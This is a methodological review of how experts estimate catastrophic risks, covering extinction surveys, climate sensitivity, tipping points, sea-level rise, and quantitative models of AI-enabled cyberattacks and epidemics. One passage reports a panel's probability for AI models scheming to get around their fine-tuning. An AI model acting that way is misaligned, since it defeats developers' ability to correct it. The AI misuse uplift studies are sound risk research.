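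FRI's surveys of the public, run alongside the tournament reported in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, showed how unstable such judgements can be. FRI first asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), before filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

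| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Nothing that happened between the two sets of answers could justify such large drops, so at least one set is hugely wrong.

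The experiment doesn't show which set of estimates is closer to the truth. The second survey also changed the answer format and added a list of examples at the same time. The percentage format may have drawn people to whole numbers between 1 and 99, while the examples about lightning and the president may have drawn them to numbers in the millions. A survey with the same examples written as percentages could separate the two effects.

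Earlier evidence doesn't settle which format to use. Wright and colleagues describe a test in which 29 of 36 students were better calibrated when they gave probabilities than when they gave odds. But the questions were about events such as the pound falling below a dollar within two months, and such forecasts don't require people to distinguish between very small probabilities.

Experts who had already thought about extinction, and superforecasters used to working with probabilities, may be less easily swayed than the public, but the experiment didn't test them. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed the tournament's figures in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He said the experts put extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters at 1%, but added that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts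 in low-probability domains". An analyst can at least ask the same question in two formats. If an expert answers 2% in one and 1 in a million in the other, neither figure is ready to use in a calculation.

### Extremes that occur together

Experts often have to judge two dangers that could occur together, such as a cyberattack and a failure of the monitoring meant to detect it. If the two share a cause, multiplying their separate probabilities will underestimate the chance of both occurring, as it did for the chain of three AI failures.

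Asking experts for a correlation doesn't solve the problem, because the same correlation is compatible with very different behaviour in the tails. In the usual bell-curve model with a correlation of 0.5, if one quantity reaches its 1-in-100 level, the other has about a 13% chance of reaching its own. At the 1-in-1,000 level the chance is only about 5%, and it keeps falling at more extreme levels. An analyst who picks this model has assumed that the worst extremes hardly ever coincide, perhaps without asking the experts whether they agree.

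*Sequential Refined Partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (2018) describes a way to ask experts directly about the tails, using terrorism insurance as an example. The analyst divides the possible outcomes into blocks and asks conditional questions, such as how likely one loss is to be in its worst tenth if the other is. The analyst then divides the blocks further and asks more questions. Each question has only one condition to keep it manageable, and the analyst calculates which answers are still possible given the earlier ones. For example, if the expert has said 40% for the worst tenth, her answer for the worst twentieth can't be above 80%, because the two losses can't be in their worst twentieths together more often than in their worst tenths together.

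Experts will never answer enough questions to determine the whole distribution. The method fills in the rest by treating the variables as being as close to independent as the experts' answers allow. This default is sensible for many purposes, but it tends to underestimate the probability of catastrophe because it gives a low probability to any combination of extremes that nobody asked about. The analyst should keep asking until the questions cover the levels at which the harm becomes catastrophic.

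### Language models as the panel

Human panels are slow and expensive. Aspinall estimates that a study using Cooke's method takes between one person-month and one person-year of labour in total. Barrett and colleagues tried a much cheaper panel for estimating the leaf-claim and defeater probabilities in a safety case. They ran a Delphi process with 50 "experts", all copies of one language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Each copy was told to play one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a technology futurist.

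In each round, every copy gave a probability for the event. Barrett and colleagues used a setting that makes the model's output more random, so that the answers would vary. The process stopped if the standard deviation of the answers was below 10 percentage points. Otherwise the copies received a summary of the answers and tried again, for up to five rounds. The final figure was a weighted average that gave more weight to copies whose answers had changed least from round to round. Cooke's method weights experts by their accuracy on questions the analyst can check. This rule does not test accuracy, so it can give a high weight to a copy that is consistently wrong.

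The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The questions had appeared after the model's training data ended, and their outcomes were known by the time of the test. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, even though the forecasters sometimes had over six months' more information. Barrett and colleagues link this to the panel's less extreme probabilities.

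Better calibration doesn't mean the panel was better at telling which events would happen. If 40 of the 100 events occurred, someone who answered 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated without showing any knowledge of individual questions. Questions on which the copies disagreed more seemed more likely to end in a wrong answer, though the result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053).

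Next, the researchers had the panel estimate probabilities for eight defeaters from the cyber safety case. It gave 67% to the concern that developers have an incentive not to shut a system down, and 19% to the concern that models scheme and get around their fine-tuning. The other six received between 62% and 73%. The researchers ran the whole process ten times and count it as a benefit that the results for each defeater varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

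This consistency shows that the procedure is repeatable. It is weak evidence that the figures are right, because the copies share the same training and so will tend to share the same mistakes. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of c, their mean is only as reliable as the mean of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × c)

independent experts of the same quality. With 50 copies and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two experts. With perfectly correlated errors it is one, however many copies the analyst adds. Different role instructions may lower the correlation a little, but a model told to be an economist doesn't acquire data that the same model lacked as a futurist. Human experts who trained together and read the same journals have this problem too, to a lesser degree.

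Some of the defeaters are also too vague to have a probability. One is that cyber risks "may outpace monitoring", with no date or measure, so no future event could show whether the panel's 71% was a good estimate. A human panel with a competent facilitator would probably have asked what the question meant.

The stopping rule makes the procedure unsuitable for rare catastrophes. The three experts who said 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 differ by up to a factor of 10,000, but their answers lie within one percentage point of each other. They would count as a consensus after the first round, before any of the experts had heard the others' reasons. Measuring agreement on a logarithmic scale would fix this fault. Barrett and colleagues suggest mixing models with human experts, who could add recent information and knowledge of their fields.

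## How do experts judge extremes that simulation models may miss?

Unlike forecasters of human extinction, climate scientists have simulation models that apply the laws of physics to the air, oceans and ice of a whole planet. The models reproduce much of the present climate, but they are least reliable for abrupt and extreme changes, which matter most for tail risk. Experts therefore have to judge how far real changes in climate could exceed the simulated ones.

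### Why a spread of models is not a probability distribution

Research groups around the world run their climate models under common conditions and pool the output in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). Climate scientists call such a collection an ensemble. The share of models in an ensemble that show an outcome can't be read as the probability of that outcome, because the share depends on how many versions of each model the groups submit. Suppose 2 out of 10 models show more than 4.5 °C of warming when carbon dioxide doubles. If the group behind one of those two submits three more versions that also exceed 4.5 °C, the share rises from 20% to 38% (5 out of 13) without any new evidence about the climate.

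*Expert judgment in climate science* (Majszak and Jebeile, 2023) describes collections of climate models from different research teams as "ensembles of opportunity", because they contain whatever suitable models the teams are willing to provide. The models are not a random sample of the possible ways the climate could work. Many also share computer code and may share its errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

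*Climate tipping points and expert judgment* (Lam and Majszak, 2022) explains why climate models may miss tipping points, the thresholds beyond which a small disturbance causes a large change in part of the climate system. The feedbacks that cause tipping may be missing from the models or poorly understood. Modellers tune their models to observations that may not include any tipping. Simulating rare events takes many long, computationally intensive runs, and researchers tend to discard simulations that become unstable or change abruptly.

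None of the CMIP6 climate models simulates an abrupt collapse this century of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water northwards. The models are not independent random samples of how the real ocean might behave, so their results don't set an upper limit on the probability of a collapse through the rule of three. With 40 such samples, the rule would put that probability below about 7.5%.

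Researchers can give more weight to models that fit the evidence better, as in *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026), but weighting cannot account for a process that every model omits. Lam and Majszak describe a cruder correction, which the IPCC makes by expert judgement. The IPCC takes the range containing the middle 90% of model results for global temperature and calls it "likely", which means a probability of at least 66%. Up to a third of the probability may therefore lie outside the range, although only a tenth of the model results do.

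### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

Climate sensitivity is the long-term warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. A 1979 report put it between 1.5 and 4.5 °C without giving a probability, and in 2013 the IPCC called the same range likely. In *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*, Sherwood, Webb and colleagues (2020) set out to find how probable values outside that range are.

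A simple equation shows why very high values are hard to exclude. Let F be the extra heat that doubled carbon dioxide traps, about 4 watts per square metre, and f the extra heat that the planet loses to space for each degree of warming. Warming stops when the two balance, so the sensitivity S is

S = F ÷ f

Sherwood and colleagues used studies of clouds and other processes to estimate f at 1.30, with a standard deviation of 0.44. The central value gives a sensitivity of 3.1 °C. Raising f by one standard deviation lowers sensitivity to 2.3 °C, while lowering f by the same amount raises it to 4.7 °C, a change twice as large.

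They combined this process evidence with the record of warming since the nineteenth century and with evidence from past climates, especially the coldest part of the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago. If the errors in these lines of evidence are independent, Bayes' theorem lets an assessor multiply the likelihoods:

P(S given all the evidence) ∝ P(S) × L(processes) × L(history) × L(past climates)

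Each L is the chance of seeing that evidence if the sensitivity is S. Here is an invented example with three possible sensitivities, all equally probable at the start. The likelihoods are relative to the one for 3 °C.

| | 1.5 °C | 3 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | 0.2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Historical warming | 0.1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Past climates | 0.3 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Product | 0.006 | 1 | 0.056 |
| Probability | 0.6% | 94% | 5% |

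The probability of 5 °C would be 39% based on the historical evidence alone and 13% based on past climates alone. It is about 5% when all three lines of evidence are combined.

The real calculation gave a median of 3.1 °C. Sherwood and colleagues then repeated it with different priors and with parts of the evidence removed.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
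| All sensitivities equally probable beforehand | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| Without historical warming | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Without cold past climates | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| Without any past climates | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| Without processes | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| Without processes, and all sensitivities equally probable beforehand | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |
| Fatter tails for many of the inputs | 2.5–4.0 | 2.2–4.9 |

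The baseline calculation gives a 7% chance that sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. Under the alternatives that Sherwood and colleagues consider plausible, the chance is as high as 18%, and that highest figure comes from changing the prior. The baseline prior treats all values of each feedback as equally probable, which makes very high sensitivities improbable because they require the total feedback, f, to fall in a narrow band near zero. The alternative prior treats every sensitivity up to 20 °C as equally probable. Sherwood and colleagues find this hard to justify, since it assumes before any evidence that the feedbacks tend to offset one another. But a reader who sees only the 7% can't tell how much it depends on the prior. Sherwood and colleagues advise relying more on the 66% ranges than on the tails, and they acknowledge that almost all of the narrowing since 2013 came from raising the bottom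 of the range.

They deliberately left the spread of sensitivities in climate models out of the calculation. That spread had just widened from 2.1–4.7 °C in CMIP5 to 1.8–5.6 °C in CMIP6.

Models still help to interpret all three lines of evidence, so the researchers looked for errors that the lines might share. Some would partly cancel out. For example, if airborne particles cool the planet less than scientists think, the historical record will make sensitivity look too high, but evidence from the dusty ice age will make it look too low. The most worrying error would bias two lines in the same direction. The warm parts of the tropical Pacific have recently warmed more than the cool parts, a pattern that the models don't fully reproduce. Sherwood and colleagues think the pattern is probably temporary, but if it is partly a lasting response to carbon dioxide, the process and historical evidence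 both make sensitivity look too high.

To test this, they assumed that half the variance in their correction for the pattern was an error shared by both lines. The 90% range from those two lines alone widened only from 2.2–6.9 °C to 2.1–7.4 °C, because most of the uncertainty in each line was not shared. Removing a whole line is a harsher test, since it shows what the result would be if that line were worthless or merely repeated another. Neither test rules out an unknown error that biases two lines, because removing one leaves the other biased.

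In 2021 the IPCC put the most likely climate sensitivity at 3 °C, with a very likely range (at least 90%) of 2 to 5 °C, which *Urban and non-urban contributions to the social cost of carbon* (2024) adopts for its climate module. Later studies have disputed the ice-age evidence, which Sherwood and colleagues considered the strongest evidence against very high values. Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Global warming in the pipeline*, judged that the ice age was colder than the 2020 assessment had assumed, and calculated a sensitivity of 4.8 ± 1.2 °C. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, found that ice sheets had amplified the cooling in a way that doesn't apply to modern warming. With that correction, the combined evidence gave a 90% range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. Cooper's figures imply a chance below 5% that sensitivity exceeds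 4.5 °C, while Hansen's imply a chance of roughly two in three.

### A survey on tipping points

Sensitivity describes how much the planet warms, but not whether the warming would also make an ice sheet or a forest collapse. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, put that question to 52 experts in 2005 and 2006, of whom 43 were willing to give probabilities. The main questions concerned five events:

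- a near-shutdown of the AMOC
- the melting of almost all of Greenland's ice
- the break-up of the West Antarctic ice sheet, leaving an archipelago
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest
- a shift towards lasting El Niño conditions, in which the tropical Pacific is unusually warm

The experts judged the probability that warming would trigger each event by 2200, even if the event took centuries more to finish. They did this for three levels of warming above the 2000 temperature: less than 2 °C, 2 to 4 °C, and more than 4 °C.

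Each expert filled in a questionnaire, giving a lower and an upper probability. An expert who was concerned about an event but doubted that there was any real danger could answer 0 to 40%. To discourage overconfidence, the researchers asked the experts to imagine a colleague judging their work 20 years in the future. The experts later saw one another's answers without names and could revise their own, but nobody pressed them to agree. The researchers averaged the lower and upper probabilities separately, using only the answers from experts with the most relevant expertise. They had no good basis for ranking these experts, so they also checked how the averages changed when they gave some experts' answers more weight than others.

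A third of the experts' probability intervals covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1. Even so, the lower ends of the intervals were high enough to matter. Kriegler and colleagues calculated that the chance of triggering at least one of the five events was at least 16% for medium warming and at least 56% for high warming. For high warming, most of the experts who judged Greenland or the Amazon put even the lower end of their interval at 50% or more.

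These minimum values apply only to the opinions of this panel. Participation was voluntary, so worried scientists may have been more likely to join, and asking about a disaster can make it seem more probable. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's press release *The odds of tipping* (2009) reported one in six and 56% as the estimated chances and didn't mention that they were minimums.

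The IPCC had called a collapse of the AMOC before 2100 very unlikely, but in 2021 it expressed only medium confidence that none would happen. Lam and Majszak link the change to a study in which an ocean model's circulation collapsed far short of the usual threshold because fresh water entered quickly. According to *Tipping points ahead* (2022), estimates of the warming needed to cross some tipping points have also fallen, from above 5 °C to between 1 and 2 °C in recent IPCC reports.

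*Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* (2024) simulated the same events except El Niño, using 11,000 combinations of thresholds, timescales and interactions. If current policies continue this century, it puts the chance that at least one part of the climate tips by 2300 at 45%, with a range of 23% to 71%. The 45% is a share of simulation runs, so it depends on the values the researchers chose to try. Some similar models also reuse earlier expert opinions. Lam and Majszak describe one from 2021 that took the strength of its interactions from the survey by Kriegler and colleagues, so its results can't independently confirm what those experts believed.

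### Judging the ice sheets

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used Cooke's method to estimate sea-level rise, which experts can state in centimetres. Twenty-two experts attended one of two workshops in 2018, in the United States or Britain. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for how snowfall, meltwater and the flow of ice into the sea would affect sea level, separately for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They did so for four dates and two temperature paths, one levelling off at 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures and the other at 5 °C. Fixing the temperature kept opinions about climate sensitivity out of the answers.

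The organisers also asked the experts how likely extremes were to occur together, such as how likely meltwater was to exceed its 95% value if the flow of ice from Greenland exceeded its own. The probability would be 5% if the two were independent. Including the dependences raised the estimates by about 15%.

| Rise from ice sheets by 2100 | At 2 °C | At 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 26 cm | 51 cm |
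| 66% range | 12–53 cm | 22–112 cm |
| 90% range | 3–81 cm | 7–178 cm |

The 95% value for total sea-level rise at 5 °C is more than 2 metres when the expansion of warmer water and the melting of glaciers are added. The 95% value for the ice sheets alone is 7.5 metres by 2200.

The worst cases differ from the average one in where the ice is lost, as well as in how much. At 5 °C of warming, Greenland contributes about half of the average sea-level rise from ice in 2100. In the worst tenth of outcomes, its share is 30%, and West Antarctica contributes about half. An analyst who scaled up today's pattern of ice loss would miss the largest source of sea-level rise in those outcomes. The experts were also less certain than a similar panel had been a few years earlier, because research had identified new ways for ice to collapse but no one could yet say how important they were.

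Three percentiles only loosely constrain the distribution above the highest one. *Probabilistic inversion of expert assessments to inform projections* (2017) fitted several kinds of curve to expert judgements about Antarctica, and the projections differed considerably, particularly in the tails. If the experts gave no 1-in-1,000 value, the analyst's choice of curve can therefore determine it.

By 2021 the IPCC was giving separate projections for processes it understood well and for those it didn't. *Global mean sea level likely higher than present during the holocene* (2024) summarises these projections. Under high emissions, the well-understood processes give a likely total rise of 55 to 90 cm this century. Under still higher emissions, and with the poorly understood processes included, there is a 17% chance of more than 1.61 metres. The IPCC used the elicitation by Bamber and colleagues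 to help produce the second figure, so it doesn't independently support their findings. Morlighem and colleagues (2024) have since simulated the Thwaites Glacier in West Antarctica and found that runaway collapse of its ice cliffs is unlikely this century. That weakens the case for one route to extreme sea-level rise, but other routes remain possible.

### Can expert judgement extend a model?

Majszak and Jebeile defend climate scientists' practice of letting expert judgement overrule models. A model contains only what its builders put into it. An expert can compare its output with theory, data from ancient climates and her experience of how such models go wrong, and combine them all in one judgement. She relies partly on know-how and intuition that she can't fully explain, so Majszak and Jebeile think others should trust her because of her training and her record of successful judgements.

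The record is the weak part of this argument. Majszak and Jebeile count a judgement as successful if it gives an informed, relevant answer where the evidence leaves a gap, even if that answer is false. An expert could give many such answers about the AMOC without being right about any of them. Cooke's seed questions do test accuracy, but only where the answer is already known.

Lam and Majszak also discuss the statistician Erica Thompson's warning that experts and models influence each other. Experts choose a model's equations, tune it and decide which of its runs look credible, and then they learn about the climate partly from its output. If modellers discard runs with abrupt changes, the remaining runs will contain few of them, and the next expert panel will find that reassuring. The panel's agreement with the models would then be no more informative than agreement between two models with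 the same code.

Thompson's objection is serious, but it applies less when an expert's reasons come from evidence that the models didn't use. Sediments and ice cores, for example, record abrupt climate changes during the last ice age that scientists associate with the AMOC. Mathematicians have also shown that a system can tip because conditions change too fast, even if it never crosses a threshold. A facilitator can find out how much a panel adds to the models by asking each expert which evidence changed her estimate.

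Sherwood and colleagues also connected several lines of evidence, but they wrote the connections down as likelihoods. Unlike with an expert's intuition, a critic can remove the ice age evidence from their calculation and see how the result changes.

### From warming to social collapse

Physical evidence can support judgements about how much the planet will warm and the sea will rise. It is much less useful for judging whether harvests would fail in several regions at once, whether governments would respond by banning food exports, or whether states would then break down. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected these questions. They give no overall probability of collapse, but propose research on mass extinction, how climate change could cause mass deaths, how political and financial crises could spread, and how to combine the findings with those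 on other global dangers.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) replied in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that climate research already relies too much on extreme emissions scenarios that no longer look plausible. This is a reasonable complaint about studies that present those scenarios as the normal course of events. But it doesn't show that researchers have studied social collapse well, because thousands of papers on crop yields under extreme warming could still leave out how governments would react. Severe warming could also follow from moderate emissions if climate sensitivity is high.

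*Climate Endgame* gives an 18% probability that climate sensitivity is above 4.5 °C. Sherwood and colleagues had a baseline of 7%, and 18% was the highest of their plausible alternatives. A cautious planner may prefer the higher figure, but should know that it is the top of a range.

Even this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about how society would respond. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of severe warming is between 7% and 18%. If it happens, the chance of a global food crisis is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that such a crisis leads to widespread state collapse is between 1% and 20%. Multiplying the three gives a probability between about 0.007% and 1.8%, so the highest estimate is about 260 times the lowest. Knowing the chance of severe warming exactly would only reduce that ratio to 100. This calculation also leaves out collapses that start at lower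 levels of warming, for example because a drought worsens an existing war.

### Storylines

Where probabilities have so little support, climate scientists can describe an extreme outcome without giving it one. A storyline is a physically consistent account of how such an outcome could come about. Sherwood and colleagues used storylines alongside their calculation, by setting out what would have to be true for a sensitivity above 4.5 °C:

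- Clouds amplify warming more than satellite and modelling studies suggest.
- Either pollution has hidden a large part of the warming so far, or the recent pattern of ocean warming has held it back more than expected.
- Either dust and ice sheets had much less cooling effect in the ice age than scientists think, or the climate responds much more weakly to changes when it is cold.

A reader who rejects the experts' prior can still consider how surprising this combination would be. The list also shows which measurements would make the combination more or less believable.

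Other storylines follow events through time. In one about sea level, the floating ice around Antarctica breaks up early, the ice behind it flows faster into the sea, and Greenland melts quickly. Engineers can use this storyline to find out which flood barriers and hospitals would fail if the sea rose by 2 metres. Bamber and colleagues recommend planning for scenarios above that level. Engineers can find the weak points without knowing the storyline's probability, but they would need some idea of it to decide how much to spend on fixing them.

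A storyline can also mislead. Each added detail makes it more vivid but less probable, since one more thing has to happen. Requiring physical consistency rules out many accounts of how an ice sheet could collapse, but no comparably strict theory limits accounts of what governments might do in a famine.

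## How are tests of AI systems turned into estimates of harm?

AI developers mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that produce a score. If a system solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, that score measures a capability. The harm also depends on how many people would use the system to attack somebody, how often they would try, how often they would get past real defences, and how much damage each successful attack would do. Nobody can simulate what criminals would do with a new AI system the way climate models simulate the climate.

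Companies' safety frameworks mostly leave these quantities out. A typical framework sets a capability threshold and requires extra safeguards once a system's test results reach it. The company then knows when to act, but without an estimate of the risk, it can't work out how much the safeguards reduce that risk or whether the reduction is enough.

### SaferAI's six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to get from a score to an estimate of harm. They work at SaferAI, an organisation that develops methods for managing AI risk. Their procedure has six steps:

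1. Choose scenarios. Each one combines an attacker, a target and a method of attack. For cyberattacks, the lists they suggest allow 560 combinations, from which analysts pick a few that are plausible and representative.
2. Break each scenario into parameters: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage of an attack, and the damage per success.
3. Estimate a baseline for each parameter without AI, using incident records, case studies and a specialist's review.
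4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks because they are cheap and work for any model.
5. Ask experts how each parameter would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve given benchmark tasks.
6. Fit a curve to each estimate and combine the curves by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for every parameter and calculates the resulting damage.

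In the fifth step, the experts follow the IDEA protocol. They answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve, how likely is a crime group to succeed at this stage?" for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. Analysts can then estimate the parameter for any score in between. One scenario can take the experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI has also tried using AI models as experts.

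To test the review in the third step, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity specialist. He objected to all three, and they concluded that the review works. It was an easy test, because they had warned him that some figures might be false. His objections were also mild. One false figure put the chance that attackers would gain administrator rights at 90% instead of 70%, and he commented only that the estimates felt "a little high".

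### A worked example

Suppose an analyst wants the expected annual damage from ransomware attacks on small hospitals, before criminals use AI. The experts give three values for each parameter:

| Parameter | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 20 | 60 | 25 |
| Attacks per group per year | 2 | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 5% | 14% | 6% |
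| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $7 million | $25 million | $9 million |

The averages come from the PERT distribution, a bounded curve that SaferAI uses for quantities:

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If the parameters are independent, the expected damage is 25 × 6 × 0.06 × $9 million = $81 million a year. Multiplying the best guesses gives only $35 million, because each parameter's highest value is further from the best guess than its lowest value is. In a simulation with these curves, about 90% of the results would fall between $13 million and $215 million.

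Now suppose the experts think an AI system would raise the average number of groups to 30, the attacks per group to 8 and the chance of success to 8%. Each increase is at most a third, but together they more than double the expected damage, to $173 million.

As with the projections for Antarctic ice, the upper tail depends heavily on which curve the analyst fits. By "highest", experts usually mean the highest plausible value, not the highest possible one, so a curve that continues past it would be just as faithful to their answers. The three curves below all give damage per attack a 5% chance of exceeding $16.8 million:

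| Curve | Value exceeded 1 time in 1,000 | Chance of exceeding $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| PERT | $22 million | 0 |
| Lognormal, with the same 5% and 95% values as PERT | $37 million | about 1 in 3 million |
| Power law above $16.8 million (exponent 1.5) | $228 million | about 1 in 290 |

Murray and colleagues chose bounded curves partly because they rule out impossible values. This is a drawback for tail risk, because a bounded curve also rules out any disaster worse than the experts had in mind.

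The researchers also acknowledge that their experts' ranges describe uncertainty about the average attack, not the variation between attacks, so the method probably underestimates the total risk when a few attacks do most of the damage. If one successful attack in 1,000 cost $10 billion, it would add $10 million to the average, more than doubling the $9 million in the example. An expert thinking about ordinary attacks could easily leave it out. The researchers recommend modelling tail risks separately.

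### From hacking puzzles to malware

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) tried the elicitation step on a single parameter. The parameter is the chance that a crime group creates and installs working malware once it has used targeted phishing emails to get into a large American company. Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% without AI.

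The indicator was Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles. The benchmark's makers recorded how long the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle. That time is a good guide to how hard AI models find the puzzle. The researchers chose five puzzles and split the experts into two groups. For each puzzle, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and write down a probability, five minutes to discuss it with their group, and two and a half minutes to revise it.

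Of the 20 experts invited, nine took part. Two left halfway through, and the researchers excluded two others who had misunderstood the question, so only five people's answers remained for the three hardest puzzles. The averages of the revised estimates in each group were:

| Time of fastest human team on the hardest puzzle the AI can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
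| 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

The researchers concluded that the AI models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

For the hardest puzzle, Group A's estimate implies an uplift of 47 percentage points and Group B's implies 13. Group A reasoned that many crime groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that can solve such puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that writing real malware involves many connected problems, while each puzzle isolates one. It also thought that few criminals know how to use an AI system well.

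Because the experts influenced one another within each group, their five sets of answers are closer to two independent opinions than to five. One member of Group B lowered an estimate from 75% to 30% after the first discussion, and the two who stayed to the end gave identical final answers for each of the last three puzzles.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had to succeed, and whether the AI could solve a puzzle every time or only once. The estimates also assume that the criminals have already got into the company and have full access to the AI, so they leave out the chance that safeguards would stop the criminals.

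The researchers think more puzzles of this kind won't help. That seems right, because both groups had the same information about what the AI could do but disagreed about what success at puzzles shows about real crime. An experiment with people doing realistic tasks would give more direct evidence about that.

### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI's companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied all six steps to nine scenarios, with Cybench and a second benchmark, BountyBench, as indicators. Nine cybersecurity experts gave two rounds of estimates for one scenario, with a discussion in between. AI models playing the role of experts produced estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values.

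In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected damage was higher with the best AI systems available at the time than without AI. It was significantly higher still with a system that could reliably solve every benchmark task. Depending on the scenario, AI mainly increased the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success or the damage. It did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

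The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder, so the estimates are least reliable for the more capable systems that decision-makers most need to know about. The AI "experts" gave probabilities close to the human ones, but their estimates of increases in quantities were often much smaller, and their answers expressed less uncertainty. Without outcomes to compare, nobody can tell whether the human estimates were too high or the AI estimates were too low.

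Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. They publish the numbers so that other experts can point out which ones they dispute. The comparisons between parameters are probably more useful than the totals, because a defender can use them to decide where to look first.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

An analyst can ask experts for the probability of the disaster itself, with and without a stated AI capability, instead of estimating every parameter. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters this way, asking for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

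The median expert gave a baseline of 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% assuming that large language models (LLMs) had gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated a similar increase using a simple model built from historical cases and expert estimates. He assumed AI would raise the share of science graduates able to make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and would also help them plan attacks. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. An online summary of the work instead gives a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The levels of risk differ between the two versions, but the risk rises six- or sevenfold in both.

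Estimates of expected harm also depend on how many deaths each epidemic is assumed to cause. Righetti calculates 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The median expert's increase of 1.2 percentage points would add only 1,200 expected deaths a year if every epidemic just passed the threshold of 100,000 deaths. These estimates of expected deaths differ by a factor of ten, although the increases in probability are similar.

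A conditional forecast can reflect more than the effects of the capability itself. If LLMs match top virologists by 2028, AI will probably also have advanced quickly in other ways, some of which help attackers and some of which help vaccine developers. An expert who takes those other advances into account will give a different answer from one who imagines today's world with only that capability added.

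### A trial with 153 novices

The troubleshooting condition assumes that a model that scores high on a biology test can really help people in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether LLMs do. Leading models already outperformed experts on several biology benchmarks, but those benchmarks can't measure whether a beginner can keep cells alive or handle a pipette.

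The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use LLMs and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had their safety classifiers turned off. The participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had to find their own methods and materials for tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

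Four people in the LLM group succeeded (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). The LLM group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are consistent with LLMs cutting the chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by about 2.6. So few people succeeded that two more successes in the LLM group would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

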